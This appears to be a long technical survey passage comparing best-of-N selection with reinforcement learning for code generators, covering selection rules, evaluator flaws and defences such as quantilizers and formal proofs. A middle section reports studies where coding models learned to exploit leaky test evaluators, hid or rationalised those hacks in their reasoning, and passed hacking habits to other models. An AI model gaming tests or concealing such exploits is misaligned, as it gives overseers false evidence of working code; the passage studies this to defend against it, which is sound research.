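where Q is the original model's distribution and β is the price of each nat. The best possible P is

P\*(x) = Q(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) / Z

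where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the second formula for the reward and put the result into the first. The quantity to maximise becomes

β × log Z − β × KL(P‖P\*)

Only the last term depends on P. It is a loss, and it vanishes only when P equals P\*.

Best-of-N multiplies each program's probability by N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the generator's output that scores below it. Since F^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) × log F), this has the form of P\*, with log F as the reward, 1/β = N − 1 and Z = 1/N. Choosing the best of 16 candidates therefore gives the same distribution as a perfect training run that rewards log F and subtracts 1/15 for each nat of KL divergence from the generator. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and a correction for tied scores.

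Because of the logarithm, moving a program from the 1st percentile to the median raises this reward by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the 99th percentile raises it by only 0.68. Sessa and colleagues say the reward discourages bad outputs more strongly than it encourages good ones, and they conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking than standard training. That seems reasonable when N is small, but at N = 64 the reward has a weight of 63 and gives little protection against a top-ranked exploit, as in the earlier example with 1% broken programs.

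### Ranks and raw scores

Ordinary training rewards the score itself, so it matters how far one program outscores another. In the date parser example, the evaluator gave C 9.7 points and the only correct program, D, 9.4. The table compares best-of-4 with the solution for training on the raw score, with β set to 0.7 so that both move the distribution by about 0.59 nats. It also shows the effect of a hypothetical fault in the evaluator that raises C's score to 12.

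| Method | A | B | D (correct) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.4% | 68.4% |
| Training on the raw score | 0.3% | 2.9% | 38.2% | 58.6% |
| Best-of-4, C scores 12 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.4% | 68.4% |
| Training on the raw score, C scores 12 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 97.4% |

When an incorrect program scores only 0.3 points higher than the correct one, reinforcement learning favors it only slightly, so the correct program is more likely to be produced than under selection. When the lead is large, reinforcement learning almost eliminates the correct program, while selection gives the same result as with a small lead. Which method is safer therefore depends on how large the evaluator's worst errors are.

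These are ideal solutions, whereas real training takes small steps based on limited samples. Gao and colleagues' curves for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning differed in shape.

### What carries over to the next request

Best-of-N selection does not change the generator. If the generator writes a top-scoring exploit once in 10,000 programs, best-of-64 serves one in about 0.6% of requests, and that rate stays the same however many requests it handles. Reinforcement learning changes the odds for everything the model writes afterwards, and these changes compound as training continues.

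Developers can train a generator to reproduce the winners of its own best-of-2, then repeat the process with each resulting generator. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-N to a best-of-N distribution is equivalent to applying best-of-N² to the original distribution. If each new generator reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, M rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-2^M on the original generator.

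| Rounds | Equivalent N | Single attempts that contain the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.7% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 81% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 99.9% |

Each step compares at most two programs, but after 16 rounds almost every program contains the exploit. The model also uses the same weights for every task, so an exploit that was rewarded on one task may appear on another.

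Reinforcement learning can also carry good behaviour over into a model's later output. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The trained model solved 36.2% of them in one attempt, while two selectors working on the untrained model's output stayed below 30% even with 32 candidates. The trained model's single attempt also beat the untrained model's oracle pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 candidates is correct. No selector choosing among those candidates could exceed that share. The comparison somewhat favours training, because the model was trained and tested on the same benchmark.

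### One evaluator as selector and as reward

An evaluator that selects well can still fail as a training reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared two reward models for software repairs that were almost equally good at selection, raising the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with one as the reward, but became unstable and finally collapsed with the other.

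The two models differed in ways that hardly show up in best-of-N results. Shum and colleagues measured how well each model separated successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range of scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models differed by 0.095. The better model's scores also matched the real chances of success about three times as closely. These differences matter more in training because best-of-N only requires the right program to score highest, while training uses the score of every attempt, including its size, to decide what to reinforce.

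Selection and reinforcement learning differ most on a task where every attempt fails. Selection can do no further harm there, because the user gets a wrong program whichever one is chosen. A training algorithm that compares attempts will still reinforce the wrong program that the evaluator scored highest, and will do so again on the next such task.

Two early, small reward models can't show how common this mismatch is, but they do show that a model that selects well won't necessarily work well as a training reward. Shum and colleagues later trained a larger model on up to 100,000 examples, with attention to all three measures. When it chose among 32 attempts, one generator's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. Using it as a training reward added 3 points over training on test results. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse when they had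 more attempts to choose from, which the researchers attribute to occasional wrong attempts with very high scores.

Kwok and colleagues also reused their selection score as a training reward. Compared with a reward given only for final success, it made learning about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on a set of robot tasks and about 1.1 times on mathematics problems.

### Three things "reinforcement learning over selection policies" can mean

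The phrase could refer to three training problems, which differ in what the developer trains and what counts as success.

| Training problem | Objective |
|---|---|
| The generator imitates its own winners | Make a single output follow the best-of-N distribution |
| The generator prepares for a selection step | Maximise the expected quality of the winner among N of its outputs |
| The selector learns to choose | Maximise the expected outcome of the candidate it picks |

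#### Imitating the winners

The simplest way to train on selected outputs is expert iteration, in which the developer samples many outputs, trains the generator on those that score well, and repeats the process. The training methods STaR and ReST-EM work roughly this way. The aim is to get the quality of best-of-N from a single attempt, so that the extra candidates are generated during training instead of on every user request.

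A generator can rarely match the best-of-N distribution exactly, so the result depends on how training measures the mismatch. Training directly on winners minimises KL(best-of-N‖P), which penalises the generator for missing any kind of winner and tends to spread its output too widely. Minimising the reverse, KL(P‖best-of-N), penalises output that would seldom win. This amounts to reinforcement learning with the log-rank reward and can narrow the output too much. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8, an equal mix reduced both measures, while minimising either alone did poorly on the other. Variational best-of-N, a related method, estimates how scores are distributed under best-of-N and adjusts the generator accordingly.

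In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a code generator separately on three equally large samples of real work by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. One sample was chosen at random, one by a "critic" that predicted which work would succeed, and one included only work whose code had all survived into the finished project. The generator was therefore imitating work from real use rather than the best of its own attempts. It solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 46.2% after training on the random sample, 47.8% with the critic's choices, and 50.4% with the surviving code. Selecting by actual survival helped more than selecting by the critic's predictions, whose gain over the untrained generator was six issues out of 500 and could easily be chance.

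#### Preparing the generator for selection

A generator that will have 16 attempts needs different habits from one that will have a single attempt. If one attempt passes with probability s, the chance that at least one of N passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and a small increase in s raises it at the rate

N × (1 − s)^(N−1)

For a single attempt, this rate is 1 on every task. At N = 16, it is 0.0005 on a task the model solves half the time and 13.8 on one it solves 1% of the time. Training for the pool's success therefore puts nearly all its weight on hard tasks, where one rare success is enough. On easy tasks, the model can try unusual ideas in some attempts with little effect on the pool's chance of success.

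Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, developed training algorithms for this objective. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model, on Python exercises. This raised its pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) observed that standard training narrowed a coding model in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 2,490 contest problems, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed.

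| Test problems | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Pass@1 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| CodeContests | Pass@128 | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Pass@1 | 21.1% | 26.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Pass@128 | 51.0% | 49.3% |

The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it lost some of its rarest solutions. This helps someone who runs it once but may hurt someone who runs it 128 times and has good tests.

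Their remedy changes the reward. For each program, the algorithm takes every group of k programs that contains it, adds up the best score in each group, and divides by the total number of possible groups. Suppose four programs pass 20%, 40%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. Their rewards become 0.32, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.50. The three weaker programs now earn almost the same, so the generator loses little reward when a bold attempt fails.

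With this reward, the average best test score among 128 attempts exceeded the untrained model's on all five benchmarks, for example 61.6% against 59.8% on LiveCodeBench. The advantage over standard training is less clear. In another experiment, with four passes through the data instead of one, the standard reward reached 62.7% on LiveCodeBench but still trailed on CodeContests.

Training to improve pass@k can also lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to conflict between tasks. On any one task, a higher success rate s improves both metrics. But all tasks share the same weights, so an update that helps on the heavily weighted hard tasks can hurt performance on the easy ones.

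The same idea applies when the selector uses a graded score. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that training a generator for any known selection step is equivalent to ordinary penalised training on a suitably transformed reward. For best-of-4, a reward of e^(10u), where u is the output's rank from 0 to 1, worked nearly as well as the best transformation they could compute. About 63% of that reward's range lies in the top tenth of the ranking, where the log-rank reward is almost flat. A generator that imitates winners therefore learns mainly to avoid bad outputs, while one trained for selection learns to produce a few outstanding ones. On dialogue and summarisation tasks, training for selection raised the rate at which the model's best-of-4 output beat the original model's by up to 3% and 8% over the best alternative method. They didn't test code.

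This preference for rare high scorers becomes a liability when the evaluator is flawed. Suppose 1% of honest attempts at a hard task succeed and the wrong ones never pass the tests. With 16 attempts, at least one program passes 15% of the time, and any program that passes is correct. If the generator instead devotes a fifth of its attempts to an exploit that passes the tests without solving the task, at least one program passes 98% of the time, but a random pick among the passing programs is correct in fewer than 4% of requests. On easy tasks, diverting those attempts barely lowers the chance of generating a correct program, because the other four-fifths still include one. An objective that counts only passes would therefore strongly favour this mixture.

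The outcome changes if the reward comes from a more reliable source than the selector's score. In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, a learned verifier chose among 32 answers to a mathematics problem, but the generator earned its reward only if the chosen answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8% with 32 candidates, and from 22% to 26% with one attempt. Standard training on the verifier's score did poorly, which Chow and colleagues attributed to reward hacking. Training a generator to work with a faulty selector can therefore make the pair more robust, as long as the developer has correct answers to train on.

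#### Training the selector

In the third problem, the generator stays fixed. The selector's action is choosing a candidate, and its reward depends on whether the program passes further tests or the user keeps it. The recent code selectors described here learn to predict that outcome through supervised learning, then pick the candidate with the highest predicted value. This is a simpler way to pursue the same objective. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, uses a model trained on real test runs to write a simulated test report and predict the reward for each patch.

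The critic that Wang and colleagues built learned from users instead. It was trained mainly to predict code survival, the share of lines from one piece of agent work that remain in the code the project finally accepts. Only 4% of about 152,000 pieces of work had a code survival label. To learn from the rest, the team had a language model mark each one for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user, and trained the critic to predict these as well.

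They tested it on the 148 SWE-bench Verified issues for which some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed:

| How the system chose among eight attempts | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained on benchmark results only | 45.6% |
| Critic trained on code survival only | 63.6% |
| Critic trained on code survival and the 24 features | 73.8% |

The best critic's gain of 15.9 points comes to about 24 issues, or 4.7 points on the full benchmark. The critic trained on benchmark results ordered pairs of attempts somewhat better than chance but did worse than chance when selecting among attempts. It is another case of an evaluator that ranks attempts tolerably on average but badly at the top. It also had less data, so the source of its labels may not be the only reason. On real work, its predictions of whether code would survive were slightly worse than guessing.

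The score of a selector trained this way is a proxy for survival, which is itself a proxy for quality. Code can survive because it is good, but also because nobody read it closely or because the project moved on. In the date parser example, users who book dental appointments would keep C, and a selector trained on their choices would learn that programs like C succeed. If the reward were the eight original tests, C and D would earn the same reward, so the selector would not learn to tell them apart. Better training makes the selector predict the outcome more accurately, but it doesn't correct errors in how the outcome measures quality.

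Learning from users is also difficult because they give feedback only on the candidate they are served. If a selector underrates some kind of program, it will stop serving that kind and will not receive the feedback that would correct the mistake, unless it sometimes serves a candidate other than its top-rated one.

### When choosing step by step improves an agent

When a selector chooses each action while an agent works, one good choice can be undone by a later one. Bhandari and colleagues give a condition under which the whole procedure still helps. It uses the advantage of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

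advantage = expected reward after taking the action − expected reward in the current situation

Both expectations assume that the original generator takes all the remaining steps without a selector. If it would succeed 50% of the time from the current state and 62% of the time after a certain command, that command has an advantage of 12 percentage points.

The agent with the selector does at least as well as the agent without it if

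average advantage of the chosen actions ≥ 0

where the average covers the situations that the agent with the selector actually gets into. The reason is that advantages add up along a run. Suppose the first choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 62%, the second lowers it to 57%, and the rest leave it unchanged. The run then has a 57% chance of success, 7 points above where it started, which is the sum of 12 and −5. (The formal version gives later turns slightly less weight.)

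The selector can make some bad choices and still meet the condition, provided that good ones outweigh them. The condition also shows why testing a selector on the generator's ordinary runs isn't enough. Selection leads the agent into new situations, such as one where its own faulty check has just reported success, and the selector has to choose well there too.

The condition does not depend on true quality. If passing the final tests earns the reward, then downloading a published solution has a large positive advantage, and a selector that always chose to do this would easily meet the condition.

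### Training on flawed coding rewards

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested how far coding models will go when cheating earns the reward. They trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard contest problems, for 500 steps each. The reward came from a leaky evaluator, a common testing tool that loads files the model has written and so lets the model interfere with the result. A strict evaluator, which calls the program separately and compares its answers, also checked the programs but did not affect training. They counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known exploits, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one.

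In one version, the instructions described the exploits. In the other, the models had already read documents about the testing environment, and the training instructions didn't mention cheating. All four models learned to hack in both versions. When the instructions described the exploits, the leaky pass rate climbed while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so nearly all the apparent progress was false. Instructions that forbade the exploits delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

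The strict evaluator used the same test inputs as the leaky one, so a program that stored the right answers passed both. Hu and colleagues report that such programs account for most of the strict passes by the two Qwen models in the second version. The count of confirmed hacks therefore understates how much the models gamed the tests.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their hacks. In the second version, it left out the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of confirmed hacks by the Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, although nothing in the reward encouraged concealment. When asked, one of the Qwen models could still identify the exploits as cheating, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

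Developers might try to prevent hacking by penalising a model when its reasoning reveals a hack. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, March 2025) found that such a penalty can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to hack.

Hu and colleagues took their three exploits and both ways of introducing them from an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in settings unrelated to passing tests. In some cases, their reasoning was misaligned but their final answer looked safe. Best-of-N involves no training, so it has no counterpart to this effect.

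A hacking habit learned in training can still reach a selection system through the candidates. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing programs by one of their trained Qwen models as examples for a new task. Confirmed hacks appeared in 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. In a separate test, a trained hacker and three ordinary models each attempted a task, and another model wrote the final program after seeing all four attempts and whether each had passed the leaky evaluator. When at least one ordinary model had also passed, the final program almost never contained a hack. When only the hacker had passed, some of the models writing the final program often kept the hack, most often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

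## Selection rules and evaluators that are harder to exploit

A developer who can't stop a generator from writing exploits can still make them less likely to reach users. The developer can keep the evaluator and change the selection rule so that a single very high score counts for less. This adds little work, because the system reuses the same candidates and usually the same scores. The developer can also improve the evaluator, which tends to take more work and gives the selection rule a new score to maximise.

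### A random pick from the top of the ranking

In *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed that an AI system should pick at random from the best fraction q of a range of ordinary actions, instead of always taking the action with the highest estimated value. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that selects programs could generate 100 candidates and serve one at random from the ten with the highest scores.

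This rule makes no program more than 1/q times as likely as it was in a single attempt. It follows that, for any kind of harm,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a single attempt

If one program in 1,000 deletes the user's files, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 serves such a program at most once in 100 requests. Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, so every extra candidate weakens it. A larger pool doesn't weaken a quantilizer's guarantee, which depends only on q. For the same guarantee, a quantilizer also picks higher-scoring programs on average. With q = 0.1, the served program has an average rank of about 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10.

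The guarantee is useful only if the generator's ordinary output is mostly safe. If 8% of programs cheat and all of them get the top scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a cheating program 80% of the time.

### Weighting candidates by their scores

Soft best-of-N also picks at random, but gives better-scoring candidates a higher chance:

probability of serving candidate i = exp(λ × score of i) / sum of exp(λ × score) over the pool

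At λ = 0, soft best-of-N is equally likely to choose any candidate, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. If the pool contains each of the four date parsers once, best-of-4 always chooses C, which lacks the full leap-year rule. Soft best-of-4 with λ = 1 chooses C 53% of the time and D, the correct program, 39% of the time, but 8% of the time it chooses A or B, which are worse than both C and D.

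The size of a candidate's lead now matters, unlike in best-of-N. If a fault in the evaluator raised C's score from 9.7 to 12, D's chance would fall to 7%. A developer can prevent this by converting the scores to ranks first.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a related rule, Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random n. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one and generates that many candidates. A program at rank u then becomes more or less likely by the factor

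(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-n with a randomly drawn n comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal solution to penalised training with the same average score. It can therefore replace that kind of training and takes less compute, but it doesn't protect against a faulty evaluator. Its expected true quality is the average of V(n), the expected true quality of best-of-n, over the values of n it draws, so it can't beat best-of-N with the best fixed N.

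All these rules need a setting, and Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds one. The developer supplies candidates with both a proxy score and a measure of true quality. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the point at which expected true quality stops rising. For soft best-of-N, this is where

covariance of rank and true quality among served candidates = 0

λ should increase as long as, among the served candidates, those ranked higher still tend to be better. In the earlier example, where the top 1% of programs are broken, the corresponding condition for best-of-N gives N = 9.5, which is between the two values that tie for best.

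In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only among the top 5%. From about 50 candidates onwards, soft selection with the best λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also tested trained reward models, but these had only 44 million parameters. When a proxy disagreed with true quality throughout, the best λ was 0, which means not selecting at all.

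HedgeTune needs the true-quality labels only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an AI judge or from a reward model too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune then chooses the λ whose outputs that model scores highest, so the model's mistakes carry over into the choice of λ.

### Inference-time pessimism and coverage

Exponential weights can still favour the highest scores very strongly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use weights that grow only in proportion to the score above a cut-off c:

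weight = max(0, (score − c) / β)

Their algorithm, inference-time pessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and find the value of c at which their weights average 1.
2. Go through a set of candidates in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. Serve the first one accepted.

If c is 0.6, a program scoring 1.0 is only twice as likely to be served as an equally common one scoring 0.8. A larger β makes the rule more cautious. N affects only the amount of computation, so the developer can raise it without weakening the guarantee.

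How good that guarantee is depends on coverage, which describes how well the generator's output includes the good answers. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C that is large when good answers are rare. If the aim is to match a system that serves only correct programs, and the generator writes a correct one with probability p, then C is 1/p. With the best β, the expected shortfall in true quality is at most a constant times

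√(C × mean squared error of the scores)

and no method that only samples and scores can do better in general, apart from the constant. Suppose 1% of programs are worth 0 but score 1, and that all other scores are exact. The mean squared error is then 0.01. If half the programs are correct, the expression comes to 0.14. If only 1% are correct, it comes to 1, which on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees nothing. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the worthless programs with top scores are as common as the correct ones.

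The measured gains from pessimism varied with the reward model. Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic method with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics, using a small generator and four reward models. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single attempt, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage because they tuned β but not N.

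### Exploits and rare successes look the same

The rules so far use only the scores, which limits what they can do. The table applies each rule to two hypothetical generators. In the first, the earlier example, the top-scoring 1% of programs are broken. In the second, the task is hard and only the top-scoring 1% are correct. For the last three rules, the table uses ranks as scores, a very large pool, and the setting that works best for the first generator.

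| Rule | Correct when the top 1% are broken | Correct when only the top 1% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50% | 1% |
| Best-of-9 | 82% | 9% |
| Best-of-100 | 36% | 63% |
| Soft selection | 81% | 10% |
| Pessimism | 85% | 8% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.14 | 87% | 7% |

The quantilizer does best with the first generator, but with the second it does worse than everything except a single attempt. A rule picks programs from the top 1% equally often whether those programs are exploits or the only ones that work. A system needs more information about the candidates to treat the two cases differently.

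### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get that information from inside the reward model. They train a small second network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The prediction tends to be poor for responses unlike those in training, which are also the ones on which the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The system then selects by

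score − λ × prediction error

They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks with up to 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N, best N | Best-of-512 | Score minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
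| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but on the other two benchmarks the system did better when it picked the most familiar response and ignored the reward model's score. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

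The extra computation per candidate is about the same as for the reward model. A more accurate predictor didn't help, because it also predicted unusual responses well and so detected fewer of them.

None of these tests involved code, where familiarity could be a poor guide to correctness. The correct solution to a hard problem may look unusual, while an exploit looks familiar if it appears often enough in the training responses. If developers also trained a generator on the penalised score, it could learn to write exploits that resemble ordinary programs.

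### Adapting the rule to each prompt or task

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between soft selection and pessimism separately for every prompt. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and look at how the K highest are spaced:

κ = average over the top K of log((1 − score in place K + 1) / (1 − candidate's score))

A large κ means that some of the leaders are much closer to the maximum than the next candidate is. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, though the term here describes the scores and not the evaluator's errors. The system then computes

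α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

weight = (1 + (α − 1) × score / λ)^(1/(α − 1))

and serves a candidate with probability proportional to its weight. Near α = 1 the weights are exponential, as in soft selection, and at α = 2 they are linear, as in pessimism. With κ₀ = 0.1, leading scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 followed by 0.90 give an α of 1.94, so the rule is cautious. If the leaders score 0.92, 0.91 and 0.905 instead, α is 1.56.

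On mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates, Best-of-Tails was generally more accurate than pessimism, and it avoided the decline that best-of-N showed at larger numbers of candidates. It would be harder to use in coding systems. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and the coding systems described earlier mostly used between three and twenty. In addition, a program that passes every test scores exactly 1, which makes κ infinite.

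The spacing of the scores may also be a poor indicator of true quality. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a smaller N would help, a measure of how spread out the top scores were did no better than guessing. This is only indirect evidence against Best-of-Tails, because their measure wasn't κ and they lacked the data to run Best-of-Tails itself.

Gui and colleagues propose using labels to decide when to cap N. For each pairing of a reward model and a task, they split the labelled prompts in half. If the top-scoring eighth of candidates in one half were correct less often than average, they capped N at the value that worked best on that half, then measured the effect on the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32.

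| Rule compared with best-of-32 | Gain in correctness, all 65 pairings | Gain, the six harmful pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | 0.0085 | 0.0924 |
| Soft selection on ranks | 0.0068 | 0.0916 |

The gain of about nine percentage points came mostly from the six pairings where selection had made results worse, all on Python exercises. Soft selection did about as well on those pairings. The cap is easy to explain, and a best N of 1 means the developer should stop using that reward model for that task. But the cap requires a set of labelled candidates for every pairing, and a new set whenever the generator changes.

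### A test with robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on simulated robots. A model proposed 75 short sequences of movements, and an evaluator simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers put known errors into the evaluator's simulation but not into the world where the robot acted. They measured how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule, over 600 attempts per condition.

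| Error in the evaluator | Best-of-75 | Soft selection, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in the positions of objects | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Without selection, the rate was 43.8%. Soft selection improved on best-of-75 by only one to four points. Khattar and colleagues chose the best of four settings for each error after seeing the results, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. The best setting also differed among the three errors, and a developer usually won't know which error an evaluator has.

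They also examined a rule that first removes every action the evaluator predicts to be unsafe. On a fixed set of decisions, this rule still chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. The filter can't remove unsafe actions that the evaluator fails to flag, and a larger pool contains more of them. The same applies to a coding system that uses one AI judge both to reject dangerous programs and to rank the rest.

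### Is plain best-of-N good enough?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable result even with the ideal N. If ε is the typical size of the evaluator's error, best-of-N's worst-case shortfall shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), while pessimism's shrinks as fast as ε. Cutting the error to a thousandth of its size would therefore cut best-of-N's worst-case shortfall to a hundredth and pessimism's to a thousandth.

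Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N than Huang and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because they use different measures. Huang and colleagues measure the average true quality of responses and the squared error of the evaluator's scores. Sriraman and Block use the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the served response is truly better than an ordinary one, and measure the evaluator's error by the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and they construct cases in which pessimism does far worse.

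For software, the most important assumption behind the win rate is that all failures are equally bad. Suppose one rule beats a single attempt 75% of the time and never does damage, while another beats it 76% of the time but wipes a database once in 100 requests. The second rule has the higher win rate, but most users would prefer the first. Where a rare failure can do serious damage, average quality is the better measure, and the case against best-of-N still holds.

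If every program is either right or wrong, the dispute mostly disappears. Average quality and win rate then rank the rules identically, and well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in both analyses. Huang and colleagues say this is probably why their method gained so little on questions with a single right answer.

In both analyses, best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and serving a random one from the top N/M, which has the same form as a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The developer can then increase N safely but still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice for anyone who can tune N.

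### Combining several evaluators

A system can score each candidate with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score, so that an exploit has to work on more than one of them. Suppose each of three reward models wrongly gives top scores to 1% of programs. If their mistakes are independent, only one program in a million fools all three, and the earlier rule of thumb raises the best N from about 10 to about 1,000. If the three share a tenth of their mistakes, 0.1% of programs fool them all, and the best N is about 32.

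Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because sometimes every member made the same kind of error. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training, but this takes much more compute because several large models have to be trained from scratch. Selecting for the combined score still favours outputs that exploit the errors the members share.

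### Keeping some tests out of selection and tuning

Developers can use held-out tests to check whether a rising internal score still means better programs. These tests don't improve the program a user gets, and holding them back leaves fewer tests for the selection rule. Suppose each test independently catches half of all wrong programs, and one candidate in 100 is correct. With ten tests, 91% of the programs that pass are correct. If the developer holds back three of the ten, the figure drops to 56%.

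Writing more tests avoids this loss but takes work. Held-out tests lose their value once a team tunes its system to them, so the team can use one set to choose between versions and save a second set for the final measurement. The second set should be used only once, so the next measurement needs new tests.

### Verdicts with evidence

An AI judge's approval is hard to check if it is only a number. Agent-as-a-Verifier, a method from November 2026, returns checkable evidence along with its verdict. For the date parser, useful evidence against C would be that it accepts the invalid date 29/02/1900. The system could confirm this by running the program once, and C's confident comments would not affect the result.

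Evidence that a program is correct is weaker than evidence that it is wrong, because one failing input proves a fault, while success on some inputs doesn't prove that the program works on others. If the system returns the candidate against which the verifier found the least evidence, it will favour correct programs, but also programs whose faults are hard to find. Investigating each candidate also takes more compute than reading it once, though a system could investigate only the few candidates that lead on a score that takes less compute.

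### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof covers every input. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a simple, well-tested program called a proof checker checks each step. Persuasive comments and stored answers can't get a false proof past a sound checker. If the specification matches exactly what the user wants, the false-positive rate f is zero, and generating more candidates no longer risks serving a wrong one.

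The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor it required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

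The proved properties are much narrower than overall correctness. For one library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but the library could still return wrong results.

The specification therefore becomes the proxy. If it defines every fourth year as a leap year, C can be proved correct and D, the only parser that handles 1900 properly, can be proved wrong. As with tests, the risk is greater when the same model writes both the specification and the program. Selection can also exploit what a specification leaves out. A date parser that rejects every input meets any specification that requires only that the parser never crash and never accept an impossible date. Such a parser is also very short and easy to read, so a system that chooses among proved programs by readability may well select it.
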